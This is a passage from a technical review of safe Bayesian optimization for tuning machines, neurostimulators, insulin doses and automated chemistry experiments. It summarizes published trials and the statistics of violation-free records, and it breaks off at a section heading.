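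They then repeated the test without the context. While the load was heavy, the search found that aggressive settings were safe, because a heavier load vibrates less. It kept using them after the load returned to normal, and the drive broke both limits several times. The same happened when they gradually raised the friction without including time in the model. The seed, threshold and margin were the same with and without the context, so the violations came only from the missing variable.

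On the real drive, the researchers changed another part of the controller, the feed-forward gain, every 50 runs. The search had not finished after 50 runs at the first setting but needed only 16 at the fifth, because the model carried over what it had learned. In a second test, they wrapped elastic bands around the axis to add friction, and the tracking error returned almost to its earlier level within ten runs. The drive stayed within its limits in both tests. When they left the feed-forward gain out of the model, the drive mostly stayed within its vibration limit but exceeded its tracking error limit.

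The positioning axis works at much finer tolerances, with encoders that resolve nanometers. The optimizer treated the payload and the length of each move as contexts. A 10 mm move and return takes about 2.4 seconds, and the software should choose the next setting in that time. GoOSE, the algorithm that expands the safe set only toward settings the optimizer wants to test, became slower with every new reading, so König and colleagues removed its search for expanders.

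To keep the safe set growing, they chose the prior so that an untried setting always looks as if it might beat the best one found so far. An ordinary acquisition function, restricted to the safe set, then keeps testing settings near the set's edge. This approach resembles Safe-UCB, which sometimes got stuck in tests by Sui and colleagues, but it worked here. Over 135 runs with changing payloads, the modified algorithm found good settings slightly faster than the earlier version, and its computing time stayed roughly constant.

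Once the model has enough data, the search stops exploring and uses the setting with the best guaranteed performance for the current load and move. It starts exploring again if it meets a new task or a violation. König and colleagues also ran the optimization on four processors at once, in two ways:

- If the software knows the next few moves in advance, it can compute their settings while the machine works.
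- Otherwise it keeps a table of settings for 171 combinations of move length and payload, which it must update before it can use new data. In one test, this version ignored every reading from its first 75 seconds.

If no result is ready in time, the machine uses the seed, so the seed has to be safe for every payload and move length. This is a stronger requirement than in an ordinary safe search.

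### Accelerators, buildings and chemical plants

Researchers have tried both safe and ordinary Bayesian optimization on particle accelerators. The trial by Kirschner and colleagues on the Swiss free-electron laser tuned up to 40 parameters, far more than any trial above. Its safety limit covered only pulse energy, so staying within it would show that the beam stayed strong enough, but not that few electrons were lost. Two studies of laser-plasma accelerators in the review by Stenger and colleagues used ordinary Bayesian optimization.

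Fiducioso and colleagues applied safe search to room-temperature control in 2019. The best controller settings depend on the weather, so outdoor temperature is a natural context. Buildings respond slowly, which limits the number of trials. If an operator can test one setting a day, 30 trials take a month, and the weather changes during that time, so few trials share the same conditions.

*VABO* was designed with vapor-compression cooling in mind, where slightly exceeding a temperature limit for a short time may do little harm but a large excess could damage the compressor. It therefore limits the total penalty for violations instead of forbidding them.

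Chemical plants are a standard motivation for safe Bayesian optimization. Stenger and colleagues use a reactor's critical temperature as an example, but their lists include no trial on a chemical plant. The closest trials were on laboratory systems of three connected tanks, and one of these trials used a crash-aware method instead of safe exploration. The evidence for reactors comes from simulators such as the Williams-Otto benchmark.

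Plants can also be slower than motors to change settings. Stenger and colleagues point out that changing a process temperature between batches can take a long time, which standard Bayesian optimization ignores when choosing experiments. Suppose the reactor in the earlier examples needs 15 minutes to settle for each degree of change. Running trials at 80, 94, 82 and then 93 °C requires 37 degrees of change, or more than nine hours of settling. Running the same trials in order of temperature requires 14 degrees, or three and a half hours. SafeOpt tests the most uncertain candidate, however far away it is, so it may well jump back and forth like this. Special acquisition functions can account for switching time, and methods that search only near the current setting avoid most of the delay.

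Each trial on a running plant also makes product that the company has to sell, so losses during the search matter as well as the quality of the final setting. This is another reason to stay close to the current operating point.

### What a record without violations shows

Like a seed's short operating record, a short trial without violations is weak evidence that violations are rare. If each run has the same independent probability p of breaking a limit, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence:

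p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trial | Clean runs | Highest compatible violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car, three parameters | 13 | 21% |
| Car, one parameter | 15 | 18% |
| Quadrotor | 30 | 9.5% |
| Rotational drive, five conditions | 250 | 1.2% |

The quadrotor's 30 clean flights are thus compatible with a failure in almost one flight in ten.

Even these limits are too favorable, because they treat all runs as equally risky. In a safe search, most of the risk comes from runs near the edge of the safe set. If ten of the quadrotor's flights were near the edge, the highest compatible rate for those flights is 26 percent. Some of the drive's 250 runs also only repeated the best setting after the search had finished. The count depends on noisy readings too, so a flight with a true score slightly below the threshold may have measured slightly above it.

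Fast machines can collect much stronger evidence of safety. The positioning axis could make 3,000 moves in two hours, and if none broke the limit, the violation rate would be below about 0.1 percent. The car would need about 100 hours to complete as many laps, at roughly two minutes each. Teams with slow equipment therefore have to rely more on the assumptions behind the safety guarantee.

A clean trial is often a poor test of those assumptions too. Two laps contradict LoSBO's slope limit L only if

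|y₁ − y₂| − 2E > L·d

where y₁ and y₂ are the headroom readings, E is the noise limit and d is the distance between the settings. In the car trial, every clean lap has a yaw-rate headroom between 0 and 0.2 radians per second, so two clean laps differ by at most 0.2. With E = 0.1, the left side can never be positive. No set of clean laps could have contradicted the slope limit, even if it was far too low. Engineers could test it better by repeating laps at a few settings and averaging the readings, or by running a realistic simulator past the limit.

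### Where simpler protection did as well

Constrained Bayesian optimization, which allows violations during the search, was faster than König and colleagues' safe algorithm in the simulated drive. They repeated each search ten times under constant conditions, and both methods found settings as good as those from a search of the whole grid. The constrained search needed a median of 18 runs, compared with 35.5 for the safe one. But it broke a limit in five of its 18 runs, and some of the vibrations were far above the limit.

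König and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower search range could limit these violations while conditions stay constant, but they argue that this doesn't work when the load changes, because the safe range changes with it. An engineer who tunes a drive once, with a fixed load, may therefore need only sensible bounds and a constrained search. The pendulum that Baumann and colleagues tuned is another machine for which a few failures would have been preferable to the many extra trials.

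On the positioning axis, the manufacturer's built-in tuning routine, which needs no GP, also kept its final settings within the vibration limit, but its positioning was less accurate than the safe search's. König and colleagues also tested a simple data-driven method that recorded 1,900 candidates on a grid of settings, move lengths and payloads. For each condition it picked the best candidate that met the limit, and it interpolated between conditions. This method often broke the limit, and the axis became unstable on a 6 mm move, which was not on the grid.

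The automatic emergency stop then shut the machine down. This was enough to end the instability, so the main benefit of the safe search on this machine may be uninterrupted production. König and colleagues consider even one run with excessive vibration unacceptable during continuous operation, and an emergency stop can't prevent that run from starting.

An interlock can also be part of the search. Some methods for tuning controllers end a run early if they detect signs of trouble, such as oscillations. They do this mainly to save time on clearly poor settings, and researchers have used them on real hardware. Ending a run early also limits the harm it can do, if the trouble develops slowly enough to detect.

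On the simulated drive, the safe search needed 17.5 more runs than the constrained search and avoided five violations, or 3.5 extra runs per violation avoided. As a rough rule, then, the constrained search finishes sooner if recovering from a violation takes less time than 3.5 runs. For a machine with a 2.4-second cycle, that is about eight seconds, so even a short manual reset favors the safe search. For a plant that runs one batch a day, it is three and a half days, so the constrained search could be faster, but the plant would then depend on its interlock working every time.

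## Personalizing neuromodulation and drug doses for patients

Slightly too much current in the wrong part of the brain can start a seizure, so counting the extra runs needed to avoid each violation makes little sense for a patient, though it does for a drive that restarts in seconds. Patients still need trials because nobody can calculate the best setting for a particular person in advance.

Neuromodulation treats patients by electrically stimulating nerves or brain tissue. A clinician chooses which electrode contacts carry current and sets the amplitude, frequency and width of the pulses. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* calls the large number of possible combinations a "parameter explosion". If a clinician could choose among four contacts, 25 amplitudes, ten frequencies and five pulse widths, there would be 5,000 settings. Testing each for one minute would take 83 hours, and patients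 tire long before that.

Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022), in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, found that the best electrode contact and the highest tolerable amplitude varied between patients. They attribute this partly to differences in anatomy, disease and electrode placement. Settings that worked for earlier patients are therefore only a rough guide for new ones.

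### Objective, constraint and seed in a clinic

The objective has to be something a clinic can measure within a trial. Tremor responds within seconds, so a patient can test a dozen or more settings in one visit. Depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder are much harder to measure. Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues (2023), in *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods*, describe psychiatric programming as a process in which weeks pass between changes and the only feedback is noisy self-reports. They propose measuring performance on a mental task instead, which might shorten each test to seconds or minutes.

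Stimulation has two kinds of safety limit. The first is physical, and software can calculate it before a trial. *Fuzzing the brain* lists limits on the total current across all electrodes, the charge density at each electrode and the timing of pulses. The second is the patient's own tolerance. A current that one person doesn't notice may make another person's face tingle or arm contract. The search has to learn this limit with a model, usually from the patient's ratings of side effects.

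The seed is normally a low dose, which makes starting easier than in most of engineering, where operators need a working machine first.

### Tuning a brain stimulator in one visit

Sarikhani and colleagues tested 15 people with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor, a disorder in which the hands shake during movement. All had lived with a brain stimulator for at least six months, and clinicians had already tuned it. Each session started with the stimulator off, after a ten-minute pause for its effects to fade, and then repeated four steps:

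1. The software switches to a new contact and amplitude and waits ten seconds.
2. The patient performs two short movement tasks, and software scores the tremor from 0 to 4 using a smartwatch's motion sensors.
3. The patient rates any side effect from 0 (none) to 3 (severe).
4. The model updates and proposes the next setting.

The search covered only contact and amplitude, in steps of 0.2 volts. Frequency and pulse width stayed at the clinicians' values.

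The score for each setting was the reduction in tremor minus a penalty of 1 for a mild side effect, 4 for a moderate one and 5 for a severe one. If tremor fell from 3 to 1 with mild tingling, the score was 1, the same as for a fall from 3 to 2 without side effects. A penalty of 4 cancels the largest possible reduction in tremor, so a setting with moderate side effects could never score higher than no stimulation.

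In the first phase, a clinician set a maximum amplitude for each contact, and ordinary Bayesian optimization searched below it. In the second phase, the software had to find the tolerable range itself, up to 5 volts. It started from 1 volt at each of the four contacts and used the version of SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant. The side-effect rating had to stay below severe, and each contact had its own GP.

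Sarikhani and colleagues did not rely on the GP alone, because this version of SafeOpt can expand its safe set aggressively. They also capped each jump in amplitude:

| Worst side effect so far at this contact | Largest increase allowed |
|---|---|
| None | 1 volt |
| Mild | 0.5 volts |
| Moderate or severe | 0 |

Much like the slope limit in LoSBO, these caps work even if the GP is wrong. They matter here because the prior mean of each safety GP was a curve fitted to the patient's own ratings during the search, and SafeOpt's theorem doesn't cover a prior that changes with the data.

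If no single-contact setting gave good relief without side effects, a second round tested combinations of contacts, with slightly different caps. The published trial counts of 15.1 and 17.7 cover only the first round. The comparison below includes the second-round trials and average tremor scores, both calculated from the patient tables.

| | Clinician set the ceiling | Algorithm found the boundary |
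|---|---|---|
| Patients (two took part in both phases) | 10 | 7 |
| Settings tested in the first round | 15.1 | 17.7 |
| Patients who had a second round | 4 | 6 |
| Settings tested in both rounds | 21.0 | 30.1 |
| Tremor score, stimulator off | 16.4 | 23.7 |
| Tremor score, clinicians' setting | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Tremor score, automated setting | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Preferred automated / no preference / preferred clinicians' | 2 / 5 / 3 | 3 / 3 / 1 |

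An earlier study by some of the same researchers, with other patients, tested an average of 25.2 first-round settings on a grid with steps of 1 volt. Both new searches were shorter, but their rules determined much of their length. The first phase included eight trials at preset amplitudes and stopped after five trials in a row without a clear improvement, so even a search that never improved would have taken about 13 trials. The safe search took more trials in total partly because more of its patients needed the second round, which may be due to the patients rather than the algorithm.

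The automated and clinical settings reduced tremor about equally, with no statistically significant difference. Ten and seven patients are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The examiner and the patient also knew which setting was active, and all but the first two patients received the automated setting first. Two patients in the first phase had clearly worse tremor with the automated setting, probably because they shook most when writing and drawing, which the search had not tested. In the second phase, one patient preferred the clinicians' setting although the automated one gave a lower tremor score. Louie and colleagues' patients similarly preferred settings that left more rigidity.

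The tables give no count of trials with moderate or severe side effects, so they don't show how often the safe search crossed its limit.

### Ten weeks with one patient

Spinal cord stimulation for paralysis needs far more trials, because each setting is a pattern across many contacts. Sui and colleagues used StageOpt, which enlarges the safe set before it optimizes, to choose patterns on a 32-channel electrode for one tetraplegic patient who was trying to regain the ability to grip. For each pattern, the team exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. The algorithm learned from comparisons between patterns instead of numerical scores.

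The patient completed 564 trials in ten weeks. The physicians were confident that the search had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, or roughly six weeks. After about 400 trials, the algorithm's patterns clearly outperformed the best one the physicians had chosen.

No trial used an unsafe pattern. If the trials were independent, the results are compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.5 percent for this patient. Because no trial crossed the safety limit, none showed where it lay, so the physicians' confidence rested on their own experience and on the safe set no longer growing. But the safe set also stops growing when the model is too pessimistic to classify the next step as safe.

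The improvement over the physicians' pattern is harder to interpret. Sui and colleagues assumed that the patient's condition and response to stimulation did not improve over time, but the ten weeks of training were meant to improve them. A better grip in week eight could come from a better pattern, from practice or from both. Alternating the physicians' pattern with the algorithm's in the last weeks would have separated the effect of the pattern from that of practice.

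### The highest harmless dose in rats

Animal studies can compare a safe search with an unsafe one, which would be unethical in patients. Cole, Connolly and colleagues did this with rats in *SAFE-OPT* (2024). They stimulated the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, through several electrodes at once. The harm to avoid was worse performance on a spatial memory task. The SAFE-OPT algorithm is separate from SafeOpt, but it also aims to learn a safety limit during the search and avoid harmful settings. It learns a separate limit for each animal.

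*Characterizing the memory deficits from asynchronous distributed hippocampal stimulation*, a thesis from Emory University, examines a technique that might reduce seizures in people with temporal lobe epilepsy. Preliminary work suggested that stimulation at 2 and 4 volts impaired memory in normal rats. Some animals might tolerate stimulation up to a certain voltage without showing a deficit.

Cole and colleagues first built a simulation from one group of rats and used it to choose the best configuration of the algorithm. They then ran SAFE-OPT and ordinary Bayesian optimization in new rats. SAFE-OPT found the highest amplitude that did not harm memory in about as many trials as ordinary Bayesian optimization, and never chose an amplitude above the animal's threshold.

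The goal here was to find the edge of the safe range, so learning the limit and finding the optimum were almost the same task. That helps explain why staying safe took so few extra trials. It would probably take more if the best dose lay well inside the range, because trials near the limit would then reveal little about that dose. The experiment also provides no evidence about benefit, since a high amplitude is useful only if it prevents more seizures than a low one.

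### Effects smaller than the noise

Tremor is a favorable case because stimulation often changes it dramatically. In many other neurological and psychiatric outcomes, the change is small compared with ordinary variation. Cohen's d, a measure of *effect size*, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of single measurements. In one human study, stimulation made people react faster on a task that requires them to suppress a habitual response. The effect was real beyond reasonable doubt, but its d was only 0.185.

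Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, collected 42 effect sizes for stimulation and drugs, each measured within the same subjects. The average effect size was 0.42, with physiological measurements such as brain activity averaging 0.69 and reaction times 0.27. About a third of the studies had effect sizes below 0.2. These figures are probably too high because the collection included only statistically significant effects and kept the largest when an article gave several measurements of one outcome.

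Small effects take many trials to detect. Suppose the best setting differs from no stimulation by d standard deviations. With n trials of each, the estimated difference has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations, so the effect is twice its standard error when n = 8/d². That takes 44 trials in all for d = 0.6, about 180 for d = 0.3, and 1,600 for d = 0.1. A GP is more efficient because it pools results from neighboring settings, but the search still has to find the best setting among many.

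Dastin-van Rijn and Widge simulated searches over amplitude and pulse width, with effect sizes from 0.1 to 0.6 and eight sessions of 150 trials per search. They compared five rules for choosing the next trial with random selection, measuring performance as the true effect of the recommended setting as a percentage of the best possible effect. For effect sizes above 0.3, all five rules passed 80 percent by the end. At 0.2, the best rule reached 70 percent. At 0.1, the best reached 22 percent, and two of the five, including the upper confidence bound, did no better than random selection.

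### Why the search collects at the edges

The failing searches spent many of their trials at the edges of the range, where the dose was either zero or as high as the safety limit allowed. The GP is more uncertain there because a setting at the edge has neighbors on only one side, and this uncertainty drew the searches to it.

Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise is negligible, and the nearest tested settings are one length scale away. A setting between two tested neighbors then has a remaining variance of 0.35, while a setting at the edge, with one neighbor, has 0.63. Any rule that gives weight to uncertainty will therefore favor the edge. In the simulations, the imbalance grew with more data, longer length scales and more variables. Noise makes this worse, because uncertainty dominates the choice when the predicted differences between settings are tiny.

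The share of trials at the edges explained only about 17 percent of the variation in final performance, so other causes also mattered. Avoiding those trials still helped a great deal. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge replaced the usual kernel with one related to the Brownian bridge, a random curve that is pinned at both ends. On a range from 0 to 1, the simplest kernel of this type has a prior variance of x(1 − x), which is 0.25 in the middle and zero at either end. Under this model, trials at the edges therefore provide no information. A second step, a *warp*, shifts the settings so that a curved safety limit inside the range falls on its outer edge, and the kernel then discourages trials at that limit too.

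With both changes, the best rule reached 70 percent at an effect size of 0.1, compared with 22 percent before. The gain was largest early on. After one session, the best performance across all effect sizes was 65 percent, compared with 7 percent without the changes.

The simulations suited the new kernel, which assumes that the response is zero along every edge of the search range. The simulated responses were designed to be zero at zero dose and at the safety limit. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge acknowledge that the kernel can't find the best setting if it lies at an edge, and they suggest widening the range in that case. A safe search can't widen the range past the patient's safety limit, and for the rats in *SAFE-OPT* the best amplitude was exactly at that limit.

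The simulations also gave the optimizer the true safety limit. That is realistic for a limit on charge, which engineers can calculate, but not for side effects. Without the true limit, the warp has no boundary to shift. The boundary-avoiding kernel would also be dangerous as a safety model, because it assigns no uncertainty at the edge, where a safe search needs the most caution. A reasonable design would use this kernel for the benefit and an ordinary one for each safety quantity. Nobody has shown how well this combination finds an unknown limit at these noise levels.

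Noise also slows the search for the safety limit. Suppose the safety reading is as noisy as a reaction time, and a setting's true safety value is 0.3 noise standard deviations above the threshold. Without information from neighboring settings, it takes about 44 readings at that setting before the lower confidence bound (with β = 2) is likely to clear the threshold, and 400 if the margin is 0.1.

### A noisy search in living animals

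Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, then tried the approach in rats. The rats had to either follow a light or go to a fixed side, and the rule changed without warning after five correct choices in a row. Stimulating the striatum, a region deep in the brain, makes rats decide faster on this task.

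Before optimizing, the team checked whether brief stimulation predicts the effect of longer stimulation. In 15 rats, switching the current on for blocks of one to nine trials shortened reaction times by 59 milliseconds, and leaving it on for the whole session shortened them by 61. The effect appeared and vanished immediately, so a search could change the amplitude after every trial. In people, effects may carry over from one trial to the next, in which case a search would have to hold each setting for longer.

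Six rats completed five days of optimization, 775 trials each. The software used the boundary-avoiding kernel with a modified mean function so that it could still find an optimum at the edge. For every rat, it found a useful amplitude close to the one found with evenly spread trials, and it settled on it sooner.

In a follow-up test, the amplitude tuned for each rat shortened its reaction time by at least 52 milliseconds, about as much as the standard 300 microamperes. Individual tuning was not measurably more effective, but it was faster than the earlier work, which had needed months of manual testing in many rats to arrive at that standard.

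The search had no safety constraint, but one on accuracy would have been useful. In most of the rats, the amplitude that gave the fastest reactions also made the animals slightly less accurate and slower to begin a trial. A somewhat lower amplitude often improved all three measures. A constraint on accuracy would have made the search account for this trade-off. But each trial gives only a correct or incorrect response, so it would take many trials to find which amplitudes keep accuracy within the limit.

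### Insulin with a meal

Choosing a drug dose is the same kind of problem as choosing stimulation settings, but with fewer variables and slower feedback. A person with type 1 diabetes injects fast-acting insulin at each meal. Too little leaves blood glucose high, which causes damage over years, while too much pushes it below 70 milligrams per deciliter, a state called hypoglycemia that can be fatal. The usual dose calculators rely on personal figures that are often uncertain, such as how much carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers.

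Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods*, tuned this dose for ten virtual adults in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for preclinical trials. The objective was a penalty for poor glucose control over the six hours after the meal. The safety quantity was the lowest glucose sensor reading after the peak, minus 70. The search started at 0.5 units for every patient and could go up to 20.

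Their algorithm borrows a device called a log barrier from numerical optimization. It tests the dose with the highest value of

A(x) + τ ln l(x)

where A is any ordinary acquisition function, l(x) is the lower edge of the confidence band for the safety quantity, and τ is a small constant. As l(x) approaches zero, the logarithm falls without limit, so the search never picks a dose outside the safe set. With τ = 0.1, reducing the guaranteed headroom from 20 to 1 milligram per deciliter costs only 0.3 points, so the barrier matters mainly very close to the limit. The method has no expanders. It relies on the acquisition function to push outward, as Safe-UCB does, and so could stop short in the same way.

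With 80 grams of carbohydrate at every meal, the search found the best dose within five meals for all ten patients. The first patient's best dose was about 6 units. The simulated blood glucose never fell below 70, although the noisy sensor sometimes read lower. SafeOpt performed about equally well in the same test. Constrained Bayesian optimization, which only weighs the probability of a violation, tried doses that Krishnamoorthy and Doyle say would kill a real patient.

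Real meals vary, so the follow-up, *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022), treated meal size and the glucose level at mealtime as contexts. Over three simulated weeks with three meals a day, the ten patients had five mild glucose lows in 630 meals, or 0.8 percent. All five occurred in two patients, and none fell below 54 mg/dL, the threshold for severe hypoglycemia. The same algorithm settings worked for everyone, and the algorithm also succeeded in 50 virtual patients from a second simulator.

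If no dose passes the safety test, the algorithm gives none. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle describe a zero dose as safe but suboptimal. This is true under their constraint, because skipping insulin at a meal can't cause low glucose, but it does cause the high glucose that the treatment exists to prevent. They also suggest the method for blood thinners, where a zero dose could leave a patient at risk of a clot. The search would then need safety limits for both clotting and bleeding, and zero would not be a valid starting dose.

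### A response that changes during the day

The same meal may need more insulin at breakfast than at dinner. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle added mealtime as another context and report that this worked in simulation, but they give no figures. The kernel can be periodic, so that yesterday's breakfast counts as a close neighbor of today's. With a common form,

k = exp(−2 sin²(πΔt/24) / ℓ²)

and ℓ = 1, two meals 24 hours apart have a similarity of 1, two meals 6 hours apart have 0.37, and two meals 12 hours apart have 0.14. Breakfast then tells the model something about lunch but little about dinner.

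Each added context variable spreads the data more thinly. Four meal sizes at three times of day make 12 combinations, and three weeks of meals provide about five results for each. The kernel lets results from one combination inform predictions for the others, but each combination still needs a dose known to be safe.

Other changes don't depend on the time of day. In the tremor study, two patients' tremor changed during the session regardless of stimulation, and tremor generally eases when a person relaxes. A clinician notices this and discounts the reading, but the watch can't detect the cause, so the model has to treat the change as noise. Disease progression is slower and goes in one direction, so it needs a model that gives old data less weight over time, such as TVSafeOpt. That model also needs an assumed maximum rate of change, which no one has measured for most patients.

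### Too few people, for too short a time

Nine patients have taken part in searches with a learned safety limit across the studies by Sarikhani, Sui and Wei and their colleagues. If a search caused a serious harm in one patient in 100, the chance of seeing it at least once among nine people would be about 9 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take about 300 people. Hundreds of trials in one person can't replace them, because some risks, such as being prone to seizures, depend largely on the person. The insulin results come entirely from simulators, which include exercise, illness and unannounced snacks only if someone programs them in.

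The comparisons are also short. In the tremor study, patients spent five minutes on each setting before the final examination. Side effects on mood or speech could take days or weeks to appear, and the benefit could fade over the same period. A useful next trial would have patients use the automated and clinical settings at home for several weeks each, in random order, without telling them or the examiners which was active.

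The shut-off matters more as the search moves out of the clinic. Sarikhani and colleagues had staff in the room, a rapid shut-off for the stimulation and a manual override in the software. They hope automated programming will let patients have sessions at home without an expert. The patient would then be the only person able to stop the search, and side effects such as confusion or trouble speaking might make that difficult. The software should therefore treat a missing answer as a severe side effect and return to a known setting.

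Insulin cannot be withdrawn once injected, so the safeguards have to be in place beforehand. A clinician sets a fixed maximum dose and a cap on how much the dose can increase from one meal to the next, and the model cannot change either limit.

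## Screening experiments in automated chemistry and materials laboratories

In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses the experiments and automated equipment runs them. The software often uses Bayesian optimization to choose. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle much like the Bayesian optimization loop, with an extra step in which the software translates each choice into a protocol for the robots. The robots can't unmix reagents, so the laboratory, like an insulin algorithm, needs its safeguards in place before each trial.

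Checks can block or stop an experiment at three points in this cycle. The planner can exclude forbidden settings from its search, a check on the finished protocol can reject it before it goes to the robots, and an interlock can stop a run already under way.

The gate matters because a protocol includes choices that the optimizer didn't make, such as how quickly to add a catalyst. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for these laboratories, gives the example of a planner that proposes adding all the catalyst at once. A simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, the gate blocks the command, and the planner switches to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. Both plans can have the same set temperature and amount of catalyst, so a safety model with only those two inputs would treat them as the same experiment. The first command never ran, so the simulation is the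 only evidence that it was dangerous.

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let a language-model agent choose which of 28 small reactions to analyze on a real instrument. Before the instrument started, software checked that nobody had pressed the emergency stop, that the request was within the limits the researcher had approved, that the sample existed and that the method was on an approved list. The software blocked 12 requests in the first 52 minutes because of authorization, duplication or queueing problems. None involved a chemical hazard, and chemists had reviewed the choice of reactions beforehand.

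During that campaign, a limit changed without review. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher wanted to raise the cap on injections from 20 to 30. The interface couldn't amend an approved campaign, so the new cap was entered directly in the database. The campaign used only 20 injections, but a temperature limit changed the same way would also have skipped the approval step.

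### Failed experiments and dangerous ones

An *infeasible* experiment gives no usable result, because no product forms, a line clogs or the synthesis fails. A *hazardous* experiment can hurt someone or damage the equipment, through runaway heat, toxic gas or incompatible reagents. Some experiments are both. A clogged line in a flow reactor takes an hour to clean if the pump stops, but may burst a fitting if the pump keeps running. Many hazardous experiments still give usable results. A reaction that overheats may give the best yield so far, and a planner that learns only from failures will count it as a success and try something similar.

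Most published methods for chemistry handle infeasible experiments and accept some failures in order to learn. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 strategies for problems where a failed experiment gives no information except that it failed. The paper states that it assumes violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic" and does not study safe optimization. In the terms used at the start, this is constrained or crash-aware optimization.

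A setting described as "unsafe" in a paper may waste material without endangering anyone. For example, *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* tests its algorithm on a simulated chemical reactor and calls a setting unsafe if the selectivity is lower than the yield.

A few studies try to keep every experiment within a limit. *Safe model-based design of experiments using Gaussian processes* (2020) planned experiments on a simulated flow reactor using a chemical model that left out one of the reactions. The method came close to its main limit but stayed within it in every experiment. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites a study in which safe Bayesian optimization cut violations by about 80 percent while tuning an isotope separation.

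### Limits the chemist already knows

Many limits are known in advance, so the optimizer doesn't have to learn them. For example, a reaction in an open vessel can't run above its solvent's boiling point, and the combined volume of two liquids can't exceed the capacity of their container.

Ordinary planners still tend to ignore such limits, because they assume that every combination of settings is available. Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*, give the example of a temperature range of 10 to 100 °C, which suits water but not tetrahydrofuran, a solvent that boils at 66 °C. Their planner, Gryffin, accepts any rule the user can write as a short program that labels a setting as allowed or forbidden. It then works as follows:

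1. Draw random settings and discard the forbidden ones.
2. Improve each remaining setting in small steps according to the acquisition function.
3. Stop improving a setting when its next step would break the rule.
4. Run the best setting found.

A second version uses a genetic search and moves any forbidden setting back to the edge of the allowed region. Neither version proposes a forbidden experiment. Discarding forbidden random settings becomes slow if less than about 1 percent of the range is allowed.

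The Gryffin planner was tested on a simulated flow reactor that attaches side groups to carbon-60 molecules for solar cells. It chose a temperature and the flow rates of two reagents, each up to 200 microliters per minute. The total flow had to stay between 10 and 310 microliters per minute, and neither flow could be more than twice the other, so flows of 150 and 60 were not allowed. About 40 percent of the flow combinations meet these limits, and Gryffin obeyed them throughout.

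The same test included cost in the objective, since the planner had to bring the share of useful products to at least 90 percent and only then reduce the price of the reagents. Gryffin found cheap recipes in fewer experiments than random search, a genetic algorithm or a standard Bayesian optimizer. Other methods weigh an experiment's expected gain against its price, and *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) cites several of them.

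A laboratory could score hazard instead of price, but the order of the goals then matters more. Suppose recipe A yields 90 percent with a hazard score of 2, and recipe B yields 97 percent with a hazard score of 6. If the objective is yield minus hazard, B wins by 91 to 88 because its extra yield outweighs its extra hazard. If the planner must first bring the hazard score to 3 or less, B is ruled out whatever its yield. The hazard score of an untried reaction would still be a prediction, and it could be wrong.

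### Learning which experiments fail

When nobody can write the rule in advance, the planner has to infer it from failures. Anubis fits one GP to the measured performance and a second model, a GP classifier, to the record of successes and failures. The classifier gives each untried setting a probability P of being feasible. Three kinds of rule combine P with the ordinary acquisition score α:

- Multiply the two, as constrained optimization usually does.
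- Refuse every setting whose P is below a threshold t, and pick the highest α among the rest.
- Average the two, with more weight on P as the share of failed experiments grows.

The simpler strategies have no classifier. One ignores failures, and another assigns each failure the worst result so far.

Hickman and colleagues ran each strategy 100 times on two realistic problems. In the first, the planner searched 1,276 candidate solar-cell materials, of which 111 were stable and seven met all the targets. Each run ended when the planner found one of the seven. In the second, it searched 270 possible cancer-drug molecules for the most potent one that chemists could make. The table converts their average percentages into approximate numbers of experiments.

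| Strategy | Materials: experiments | Materials: failures | Drugs: experiments | Drugs: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 174 | 156 | 136 | 36 |
| Ignore failures | 114 | 99 | 21 | 7 |
| Record failures as the worst result | 54 | 43 | 32 | 8 |
| Refuse if P is below 50% | 52 | 39 | 29 | 8 |
| Refuse if P is below 80% | 74 | 58 | 44 | 9 |

Hickman and colleagues write that the 50 percent threshold avoided about 180 failed experiments on the materials problem. That number matches the 14 percent relative drop in the failure rate applied to all 1,276 candidates, but the searches stopped long before testing them all. According to the table, the threshold avoided about 60 failures compared with ignoring failures, and only about four compared with recording a bad result for each one, which needs no classifier.

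On the drug problem, the strictest threshold had the lowest failure rate, 20 percent, against 33 percent for the planner that ignored failures. It still had slightly more failures in total than that planner, because it needed twice as many experiments to find the best molecule. For a laboratory that pays for each failure, the total matters more than the rate. The drug data are also partly synthetic, because chemists had tried only 96 of the 270 molecules and a model predicted which of the others would fail.

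The simple rule of recording a bad result had the fewest failures on three of four smooth test functions. But the bad scores also lowered the model's predictions just inside the feasible region, where the best design often lies, as Tian and colleagues found in their engineering problems.

None of these thresholds is strict enough when a failure would be dangerous. Hickman and colleagues recommend a threshold near 80 percent for highly inconvenient violations, in which they include preparing dangerous substances. That threshold allows an experiment with a 20 percent chance of failure, and ten independent experiments at that risk have an 89 percent chance of at least one failure. Under the reactor's safety test with β = 2, a borderline setting had a 2.3 percent chance of failure. A classifier also needs examples of failures before it can predict them, so it cannot be the only protection against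 an explosion.

### A reaction that ignites within one degree

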